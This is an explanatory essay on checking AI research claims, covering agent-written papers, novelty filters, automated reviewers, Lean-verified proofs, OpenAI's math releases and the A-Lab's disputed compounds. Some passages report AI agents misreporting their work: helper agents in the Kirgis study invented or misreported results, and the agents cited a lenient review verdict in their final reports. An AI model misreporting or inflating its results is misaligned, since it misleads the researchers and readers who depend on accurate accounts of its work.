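A high score can be genuine without showing what produced it. Developers of program-search systems often credit the search method, but that conclusion requires a comparison with a simpler search. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2025) makes this comparison on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. A simple random search, in which a language model also writes the programs, matched AlphaEvolve on four. With similar resources, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program-search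 system, on seven. The people who set up those problems may deserve part of the credit.

The same question came up years earlier in neural architecture search, in which a program looks for better neural network layouts. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) compares ENAS, then a leading method, with a random search that stops unpromising candidates early. The random search did at least as well on both standard benchmarks. This does not count against the networks that ENAS found, but it means their scores were poor evidence that its search method was better than random search.

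### Two research questions and their original authors

People who have spent months on a research question are well placed to judge whether an experiment can answer it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They then asked an author of each paper to review the result.

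Each agent was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and work for days at a time. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, access to GPUs and the web, and instructions to write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference.

The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's parameters. The agent picked five traits, such as formal, cheerful and cautious. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, an author of the original paper, scored the result 2 out of 6, a rejection. He found the choice of traits arbitrary and noted that the results didn't extend to a larger set of ten. He also objected to the main measurement, a count of the model's words that appeared on a list for each trait. The agent had trained the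 model on text typical of the trait, so the model could score well just by repeating that vocabulary. This is a metric fault, because the count may be exact without measuring personality.

The second question was about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models become less accurate when new data differ from the data they were trained on. The agent had to design an alarm that uses the model's internal workings to detect harmful changes, without knowing the right answers for the new data. Its early attempts failed, and it concluded that internal signals had no advantage over methods that ignore the model's internals. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, an author of the original paper, gave the result 1 out of 6. He called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few signals doesn't show that all signals fail.

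Nguyen also found that the alarm the agent recommended instead largely repeated published methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real changes (guessing scores 0.5). An average over mostly artificial data would have hidden that weakness.

Kirgis and colleagues also criticise both agents for giving up on ideas after experiments too small to settle them. Noise can hide a real gain as well as create a false one, as in the selection error. Suppose a new method is 1 point better than the old one, each run has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and researchers accept a gain only if it exceeds two standard errors. With one run of each method, the standard error of the difference is 0.71 points, and they would detect the gain only 28% of the time. With eight runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.25 points, and they would detect the gain 98% of the time.

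### What the agents' own reviews had found

The agents had received warnings about most of these faults. Each could send its paper to a second AI agent that read only the PDF and reviewed it by the conference's criteria. In the last review of the alarm paper, the reviewer objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's criticism. In the last review of the personality paper, the reviewer called the chosen traits "the friendliest possible case" and questioned how a fixed word list could distinguish wordiness from a change of topic.

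This reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, and didn't redesign the experiments. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the reviews mixed the most serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The reviewer was also too lenient, usually returning a "weak reject" for papers the human experts rejected outright. A separate review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

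These reviews were much more useful than those of the first AI Scientist's reviewer, which Beel and colleagues' audit found had missed serious faults. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

Both papers reported mainly negative results and neither passed its own review, so neither was a spurious breakthrough. The agents also dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. In the personality project, a comparison with a rival method using the same training budget overturned the main claim, and the agent reported this. In the other project, a second test briefly seemed to reverse the negative finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents had invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five before the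 final draft.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents design bad experiments. The reviewers knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have pushed the second agent towards claiming that no such signal was useful.

Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why their experiments were so small. The choice of model and software doesn't fully explain it either. When the team repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own agent program, Codex, the new agent used real-world data with genuine changes, but its experiments were again too small. It had spent most of its budget trying out ideas before it began to scale one up.

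## What literature searches and peer reviewers let through

Viet Nguyen objected that the alarm paper largely repeated published methods, and better experiments would not have answered that objection. AI research systems search the literature to avoid such repetition, and some then send the finished paper to a reviewer. Both checks rely almost entirely on text, and both have let through work with serious faults.

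### How a system decides that an idea is new

The 2024 version of The AI Scientist uses a language model to decide whether a proposed idea is novel. The model reads the idea and writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. The database returns up to ten papers, each with its title, authors, venue, year, citations and abstract. The model then either decides or writes another query. It can do this for up to ten rounds, so its decision is based on at most 100 abstracts. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel.

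A literature search can prove that an idea is old by finding a single matching paper, but finding none is weak evidence that the idea is new. Worse searches let more old ideas pass as new. For the later version of the system, the prompt published by Yamada and colleagues includes an instruction to search at least once, and the model that proposed the idea also decides when to stop searching and finalise it.

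Beel and colleagues audited the 2024 version and found that it had labelled all 12 ideas novel, although at least four were already known. One was micro-batching, an established technique that splits each batch of training examples into smaller pieces. The novelty filter had occasionally rejected an idea in earlier trials, so it didn't approve everything automatically.

Beel and colleagues think the likely cause is that the system matches keywords and doesn't synthesise what it finds. That would explain the micro-batching error, because a search for micro-batching in energy-saving recommendation algorithms could easily miss papers about micro-batching in general. It explains the e-fold cross-validation error less well, because published papers used exactly that name and Semantic Scholar listed them. The system missed those papers when it checked the idea, and its finished manuscript didn't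 cite them either. The auditors may have contributed to this error by asking for an alternative to ordinary cross-validation "named e-fold cross-validation", which could have led the model to treat the name as new.

The micro-batching idea never became a paper because its code failed to run. The e-fold idea did become one, so a reader of that manuscript could have mistaken a published method for a new one. The seven manuscripts had a median of five references, and only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later.

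### Published methods in new words

A larger study suggests that such misses are common. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-generated research documents and look for earlier papers with the same method. Ten of the documents were papers that Sakana had presented as examples of The AI Scientist's work. The other 40 were proposals from a system that Chenglei Si and colleagues built in 2024. Si's team had published four of these as examples, and Gupta and Pruthi used the system to generate the remaining 36.

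The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant much of it combined two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both as plagiarism. They emailed the earlier papers' authors about every 4 and 5, and adjusted the scores based on the replies.

Gupta and Pruthi contacted the authors, who confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%). The figure rises to 36% if it includes the cases in which they couldn't reach the authors. Three of the ten AI Scientist papers were among the confirmed cases.

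In one of the proposals Si's team published, the system used a "resonance graph" to estimate a language model's uncertainty. An expert traced the method to a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues, who confirmed the match. Their paper called the same thing a weighted adjacency matrix, so a search for "resonance" would be unlikely to find it. The experts in Si's original study had missed it too, but their task was to rate proposals for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, not to look for a source.

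Si's system has a novelty filter much like The AI Scientist's, and it removes only about 1% of proposals. Of the 36 new proposals, all of which passed the filter, seven (19%) were confirmed copies. At these rates, the filter would remove one of every 100 proposals and leave about 19 copies among the rest, so it would catch at most about one copy in 20. The sample is small, but the true rate of copying would have to be much lower for the filter to look effective.

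A similar filter did better on an easier test. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as new proposals, each copied from a single source. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51% of the copies using up to five rounds of Semantic Scholar searches, and GPT-4o caught 69% the same way. When given the source paper, both models recognised about 89% of the copies, so finding the right paper was harder than recognising it. Neither Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, nor OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, caught any of the 36 copies they were tested on. Every proposal was a copy, so the results don't show how often these tools would flag original work.

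The 24% figure has weaknesses too. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, which may have led them to see too much of it, and in four cases the earlier paper's authors lowered the score by at least two points. Authors may also be quick to recognise their own ideas in someone else's work. The experts weren't given human-written proposals to examine in the same way, so the study can't show whether AI systems copy more than people do. But it does show that passing the filter is poor evidence of novelty.

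### Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025, people at OpenAI made the opposite mistake by presenting the results of a successful literature search as new. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a website that records which are still open. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

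Bloom replied that this badly misrepresented what had happened. His site lists a problem as open if he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that GPT-5 had found only existing solutions, but argued that this was still valuable because searching the mathematical literature is hard.

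Bubeck has a point, since old papers may state a result in unfamiliar notation or prove it in passing, and Bloom, who knows these problems well, had missed such papers. But the number of new solutions fell from ten to zero, so the announcement was clearly a spurious breakthrough. The mathematics was sound. The error was taking "open" on one website to mean "unsolved", and nobody needed to rerun anything to find it. Reading the papers that GPT-5 had found, or asking Bloom, would have been enough.

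### A dispute over who found an enzyme system first

A literature search cannot find unpublished work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had identified an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

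Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had shared key ones with Anthropic's models while using them over three years to write code and draft manuscripts, The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic may have used this material to train later models, and that his work therefore partly guided Claude.

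Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. It said Claude's key contribution was to recognise the repeats and an associated protein as part of one system, which Mestre says his group had done more than a year earlier. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself, and there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work.

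The dispute is about priority and independence, and Mestre doesn't claim that the finding is false. If his account is right, his group saw the same pattern, which makes the pattern more likely to be real. His dated files could show whether he found it first, but it would take an inspection of Anthropic's records to show whether his material reached Claude's training data. So far the public has only the company's statement. A fuller account of the prompts would also help, since according to The Irish Times, Anthropic's scientists did not describe precisely what they had asked the agents to do.

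Anthropic's researchers haven't established what the system does, so the finding's importance is still unclear. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told reporters that the results were "very interesting" but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. On present evidence this isn't a spurious breakthrough, though it could become one if the system proves much less significant than the announcement implied.

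### How Sakana validated its automated reviewer

A reviewer might notice a known result that the literature search missed. But the automated reviewer that Yamada and colleagues built doesn't search the literature, so it can identify a result as known only if its language model, o4-mini, learned it in training.

The team validated the automated reviewer by comparing its verdicts with the decisions of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. The comparison used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and a second set from 2025. The human baseline came from an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, which sent about 10% of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees. The second committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers the first accepted (48%) and rejected 462 of the 558 the first rejected (83%). The average of these two percentages, called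 balanced accuracy, is 66%. The automated reviewer scored 69% on the 2017 to 2024 papers and 66% on those from 2025.

Although the averages are similar, the automated reviewer leans towards acceptance. Suppose it judged 1,000 submissions at ICLR's 2025 acceptance rate of 32%. With its error rates on the 2025 papers, it would accept about 266 of the 320 papers the conference accepted and 354 of the 680 the conference rejected, so only 43% of its acceptances would match the conference's. For a human committee with the NeurIPS error rates, the figure would be 57%.

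The reviewer's verdicts depend heavily on its instructions and the model it runs on. In the team's trials, telling it to reject when uncertain cut the share of conference-rejected papers it accepted from 45% to 18%, but raised the share of conference-accepted papers it rejected from 15% to 41%. Changing the model had an even larger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the papers the conference had rejected, while GPT-4o accepted only 3% of them but rejected 88% of the papers the conference had accepted. Beel and colleagues ran the 2024 system on GPT-4o, which may be why its reviewer rejected nine of the ten human-written papers they gave it.

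A more basic problem is that this validation measures agreement with people who also judge mainly from the paper. A reviewer could match every conference decision and still miss every false result that the conference missed. Testing whether the reviewer can catch false results would require giving it papers with known errors, as Luo and colleagues did with their planted faults. Yamada and colleagues suggest that adding experiment logs could improve the reviews, but say they used only the finished paper because human reviewers usually do the same.

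### The workshop paper

The most prominent evidence for The AI Scientist's quality comes from human reviewers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, give a detailed account of the 2025 workshop test. The workshop, part of ICLR, was called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" and focused on negative and unexpected results. It received 43 submissions, including the system's three. By the later account in Yamada and colleagues, the reviewers knew that some were AI-generated but not which ones. (The 2025 account contradicts itself about whether they knew beforehand.)

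The paper that passed received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would probably have accepted it if it had not been withdrawn as agreed. The other two did not pass.

Humans had done a lot of selecting by then. The successful paper came from one of 25 ideas, and the team chose it from 24 write-ups of that idea. In total, the team chose its three submissions from 37 write-ups. Nobody edited the text or the code, so the paper was the system's own work, but its scores are weak evidence of the quality of the system's typical papers.

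The paper tested a way to help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The network was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running memory called the hidden state. The system added a training penalty for large changes in this state from one step to the next, then tested the network on invented arithmetic expressions. The penalty didn't significantly improve the results and sometimes made training worse. The paper reported this negative result, so it announced no false advance. The advance Sakana announced was that an AI-generated paper had passed peer review.

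### Errors that the reviewers did not raise

Sakana's team examined the paper and its code and found several faults:

- About 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets.
- The text could lead readers to think that the penalty applied to the hidden state, when it applied to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input symbols.
- One caption misinterpreted the validation loss, a measure of error on data not used for training.
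- One figure showed a version of the network with attention (a mechanism for weighing different parts of the input) clearly beating the plain LSTM, although the text claimed otherwise.
- The paper cited general textbooks and left out the 1997 paper that introduced the LSTM.

The overlap is the most serious of these because it undermines the main conclusion. If 57% of the test expressions were also in the training data and the network had memorised them, a real gain of 10 percentage points on the other 43% would appear as a gain of only 4.3 points overall. The experiment could therefore have missed a useful effect of the penalty on new expressions.

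*The AI Scientist-v2* prints two of the three reviews and a summary of all three, and none of them mentions these faults. The reviewers reasonably asked the paper to add a better explanation of why the penalty should work, other types of network and more realistic tasks. One reviewer described the penalty as acting on the hidden state, the misreading that Sakana's team had warned about. The same reviewer wondered whether attention might help, though the paper already had a figure relevant to that question. The other printed review gave the paper a 6 with a self-rated confidence of 2, which on the review form means it is "quite likely" that the reviewer missed central parts.

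A careful reader could have found the misleading caption and the contradicted claim in the PDF, but finding the overlap required the code or the data. Sakana had also checked the code before submission, and either missed the overlap or didn't consider it a reason to drop the paper.

Yamada and colleagues published their account of the whole project in Nature on 26 March 2026. In the main text, they discuss the system's weaknesses in general terms, such as incorrect implementations, a lack of methodological rigour and inaccurate citations, and leave the detailed analysis of the three papers to the supplement. They say plainly there that only one of the three met the workshop's standard and that none was good enough for the main conference. Yet in the supplement's section on selection they describe all three as "demonstrating conceptual soundness, experimental rigor, and professional presentation",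 which is hard to reconcile with a 57% overlap between training and test data. Sakana AI was also generous in calling the workshop review a "rigorous human peer-review process" in its announcement of the article.

Autoscience Institute made a similar claim for its system, Carl, in 2025. Yamada and colleagues argue that Carl was less autonomous, because people wrote the related-work sections and edited other parts of its papers. They add that Carl's papers went to a track for very short papers with lower standards, where the average recommendation was to reject. Yamada and colleagues were competitors of Autoscience, and both teams wanted to be first.

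### What acceptance is evidence of

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so if its decisions were independent, it had a 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, chance of accepting at least one of three ordinary papers. One acceptance in three is therefore unimpressive by the workshop's standards. Still, the system wrote a paper that experienced readers found interesting, clear and suitable for the workshop, which few people would have expected a few years earlier.

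Acceptance is good evidence of those qualities. It is also some evidence that the conclusions are plausible given the paper's numbers, although the overlooked figure shows that reviewers can miss even a visible contradiction. But it is very weak evidence that the numbers came from a valid test, because a reviewer who doesn't run the code has to trust that the training and test data were separate, that the program matches the description and that the experiments took place.

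If the result had been positive, the same three reviewers would have been no better able to detect the overlap. The paper could then have reported its score accurately and still claimed a false advance because of the leakage.

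## Faulty proofs and misread laboratory measurements

The workshop's reviewers could not have found the overlap between training and test sets without the data. In mathematics the whole argument is on the page, and a program can check every step of a proof written in Lean. Few fields have a check that strong, though it covers less than people often assume. Chemists who make new materials have to infer from a measurement what they made, and in 2023 a robotic laboratory left that inference to software.

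### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results it has already accepted. A wrong sign or a forgotten case makes the proof fail, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

Lean also lets people work on unfinished proofs by accepting the word "sorry" in place of a step and issuing a warning. When OpenAI published ten results from its Astra models in August 2026, the files had a "sorry" count of zero, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), so the formal proofs had no missing steps. That count wouldn't reveal an unproved assumption added as an axiom, but Lean can list the axioms behind any proof.

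Lean can check a proof, but it can't check whether the statement being proved is the one people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If the Lean version leaves out the word "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept a one-line disproof of "Fermat's Last Theorem". Every step of the disproof is correct, so somebody has to read the statement to notice the mistake.

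### Erdős problem 124

Something similar happened at the end of November 2025, weeks after OpenAI staff had presented published solutions to Erdős problems as new. Vlad Tenev, a co-founder of Harmonic, announced on X that the company's system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean by itself, and he described the problem as open for nearly 30 years. The mathematician Boris Alexeev had run Aristotle on a formal version of the problem.

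The problem concerns a few different number bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of one number per base, where each number uses only the digits 0 and 1 when written in its base.

A number with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 is a sum of different powers of 3. The task is therefore to build whole numbers from the powers of all the bases, using each power at most once. For 3, 4 and 7, the sorted list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. A short argument shows that this always works:

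1. Suppose the powers used so far add up to S and can make every total from 0 to S. If the next power, x, is at most S + 1, then including it makes every total from 0 to S + x possible.
2. For each base d, the smallest power not yet used is at least x. The powers of d before it therefore add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Adding these sums over all the bases gives an S of at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x is at most S + 1, and the first step applies again.

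This makes every whole number, including the small ones. It's a neat argument, but it's too easy to have resisted experts for 30 years.

The version that Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed in a 1996 paper is harder because it leaves out the 1s. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, which can't make 1, 2, 5 or 6. The argument above therefore can't begin, and any proof has to show that the gaps eventually stop. The bases also must have no common factor, since powers of 3, 6 and 9 without the 1s can only make multiples of 3.

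Thomas Bloom explained that Aristotle had solved the easier version of the problem, which was the one stated on Bloom's website. The harder version, from the 1996 paper, was still open. Aristotle's proof of the version it was given was not in doubt, but the announcement overstated the result, because "open for nearly 30 years" described the harder version. Lean could not detect this mismatch, but a comparison with the 1996 paper would have revealed it before the announcement.

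### Verified proofs that people misread

A formal proof can also differ from the paper published with it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations for fluid motion and is one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the paper and proof narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not. OpenAI said it wouldn't claim the prize.

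A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not match the paper's argument. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a valid solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

This is like a machine-learning paper whose method doesn't match its code. If Hansen is right, the theorem is true and the announcement was not a spurious breakthrough. But a mathematician who wants to learn why the theorem is true will study the paper, whose argument Lean has not verified. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, told a meeting at the Royal Society that AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

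The dispute over OpenAI's next prize-problem claim extends to what the theorem means. On 26 October, the company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. The prize problem also requires a proof of a "mass gap", roughly that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private for about a month while they checked it.

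The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, writing in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* after the committee published the material, says the assessments of the pure Yang–Mills part mainly check that the Lean version matches the claims in ordinary language. Problem 124 lacked that check. Woit objects that the claims themselves are misleading, and he denies that the proof solves half of the prize problem. He also objects to OpenAI's description of another part as "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of the known particles, because the construction has no Higgs field, which in that theory gives many particles their mass.

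Woit calls the whole thing a publicity stunt, and the post asserts the point about the prize problem without fully arguing it. The missing Higgs field is a more concrete objection, which any physicist can check against the manuscript. Lean can't settle it, because whether a construction counts as a completion of the Standard Model is a question about physics.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's largest release combined formal proofs with many ordinary ones. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. Most of these results came from one fixed procedure, which used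 an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results had a Lean proof and 216 did not. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

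Less than 24 hours after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three, dated 18 September, was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional shapes. These classes are a well-known test of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

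A single sign error can invalidate a long proof because proofs often need two quantities to cancel. If a proof relies on 5 − 5 = 0 but the correct calculation is 5 + 5 = 10, every step that used the zero is invalid.

OpenAI added a notice explaining the gap to each withdrawn manuscript and revised 14 others. Its list of changes, which Retraction Watch quotes, ranges from "proof repairs" and "corrected statements" to a single outdated citation. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a report in The Conversation that some of the corrected papers had faults that invalidated their conclusions.

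Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Both could be true if the experts worked for the company or wrote to it, but neither article names anyone. If the audit did find the error, it's odd that OpenAI audited the manuscript only after publishing it, when it was already 18 days old.

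The withdrawn argument almost certainly had no complete Lean proof, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step. Lean could have verified a different proof of the same theorem, as apparently happened with Navier–Stokes, but then OpenAI could have replaced the argument with that proof and kept the result.

The two dependent manuscripts illustrate a risk of releasing so many connected results at once. Suppose each argument has an independent 2% chance of containing a fatal error. A paper that also relies on two earlier papers then has a 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, chance of failing. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised the error had spread and that he expected more. In Lean, a result that uses an earlier theorem is complete only if that theorem's proof is also complete, so the dependence is at least visible.

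The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This figure counts only the problems people had found and fixed in about a day, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. He is mainly concerned about the results with no Lean proof.

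The unverified results are probably less reliable than the 42% that passed were before anyone checked them. If OpenAI tried to formalise every result, the unverified ones include those where the attempt failed, and a false proof always fails. If it formalised the easiest results first, the rest are longer or more intricate, and so more likely to contain errors.

### Reading 722 manuscripts by hand

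If a proof isn't written in Lean, an expert has to read it to check it, which takes time even for a few problems. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians ran an experiment called First Proof, posing research problems and keeping the answers encrypted. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI's researchers estimated that their model had solved at least five. But Scientific American reported that as soon as the organisers released the answers, experts began to question some submitted solutions that had at first looked credible.

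The October release required the same kind of reading on a far larger scale. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae, and he warned that acceptance would take time. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that even going through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts was overwhelming.

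The quality of the writing varied too. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, Melissa Lee of Monash University reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about a high-profile result, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". Language models are unreliable reviewers, so this is weak evidence of an error, and it doesn't give readers a quick way to sort the papers. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had seen cited other mathematicians better than before, and Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the release began a new era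 for mathematics.

Townsend argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This seems right. The company would have lost little by holding back the others until someone had formalised or refereed them, and the three withdrawn papers would probably never have appeared. The argument for releasing everything is that outsiders can find errors faster than one company can, and that a correct proof is useful to other mathematicians even before Lean has checked it. OpenAI says it welcomes peer review and will withdraw what it can't repair. It also keeps earlier versions public, so anyone can see what changed. These are good rules for corrections, but they leave the first round of checking to people who didn't ask for the work. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work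 with commercial AI companies, made that complaint in a statement and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge the unverified results. In a hypothetical example, a model writes a proof for each of 4,000 problems, and 300 of the proofs are correct. An informal check that accepts 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones would accept 285 correct proofs and 185 wrong ones, so 39% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If the model had attempted only 400 problems and still solved 300, that figure would be under 2%. Readers therefore need to know how often the model failed and what it did when it failed. If it reports that it found no proof for the hard problems, the check has far fewer false proofs to catch.

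### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had no equivalent of Lean to check its results. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Nature, November 2023). The lab tried to make 58 compounds that computer calculations had predicted would be stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed how to make them, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products. When a recipe failed, the software chose another. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 compounds in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

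The claim depended on identifying the powders correctly. The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction, which measures the distances between layers of atoms in a crystal. X-rays reflect strongly from layers a distance d apart only at an angle θ for which

λ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength of the X-rays. Each crystal structure produces its own series of peaks. But similar structures can produce very similar peaks. At a common laboratory wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), changing d from 3.00 to 3.01 ångströms moves a peak by only about a tenth of a degree on the detector's scale.

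The A-Lab used a machine-learning model to compare the measured pattern with reference patterns and suggest which compounds the powder contained. A second program then used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts the compounds' calculated patterns until their sum fits the measured one, to estimate how much of each compound was present. The A-Lab counted a synthesis as a success if the target made up more than half of the product. As far as the team knew, nobody had made the targets before, so the reference patterns for them came from predicted structures.

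The second step finds the best fit among the compounds the first step proposes. If the powder contains a different compound with a similar pattern, the fit can look acceptable, and the program will report a percentage for a compound that isn't there.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the A-Lab's reported products one by one and concluded that it had not discovered any new material. Some of the fits were so poor that an experienced chemist would have rejected them. Disorder was a more interesting problem and affected about two-thirds of the claimed successes.

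In a crystal with equal numbers of two metals, the metals can alternate in a fixed pattern (an ordered compound) or occupy the same positions at random (a disordered one). The calculations had predicted ordered compounds, but in many cases chemists already knew a disordered compound with the same ingredients, and Leeman and colleagues argued that the A-Lab had probably made that one.

The difference shows up in the diffraction pattern as a set of extra peaks, which only the ordered version has. In the simplest alternating structure, the strength of an extra peak relative to a main peak is roughly

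((A − B)/(A + B))²,

where A and B are the numbers of electrons in the two atoms. For magnesium and tin, with 12 and 50 electrons, the ratio is 0.38. Those peaks would be obvious, so their absence would rule out the ordered compound. For iron and cobalt, with 26 and 27, the ratio is 0.0004, and the peaks would disappear in the noise. An ordinary X-ray pattern then can't tell the two versions apart, and a claim to have made the new one needs another kind of measurement.

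Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, defended the work. He accepted that a human expert could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair description of the robotics, which ran for 17 days and produced powders, but it does not support the headline claim, because the figure of 41 counted new compounds, not completed experiments. Leeman and colleagues showed that the evidence did not establish a new material in any of the 41 cases. That is enough to undermine the claim of discovery, even though they did not prove every identification wrong.

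OpenAI's readers were better placed than the A-Lab's, even though OpenAI had a Lean proof for fewer than half of its main results, because they could see which results had passed this strong check and focus their doubts on the others. The A-Lab's software applied the same weak test to all 41 samples. A method that overlooks disorder will overlook it every time, so the errors would not average out. Once chemists understood the fault, they had to reconsider the whole list.

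Ceder's group has since changed how its software analyzes diffraction patterns. Fei and colleagues (2025) describe a program called *Dara*, which searches plausible combinations of known compounds and refines each promising one. If several fit the measurement, *Dara* reports them all so that researchers can choose among them using expert judgment or a further measurement.

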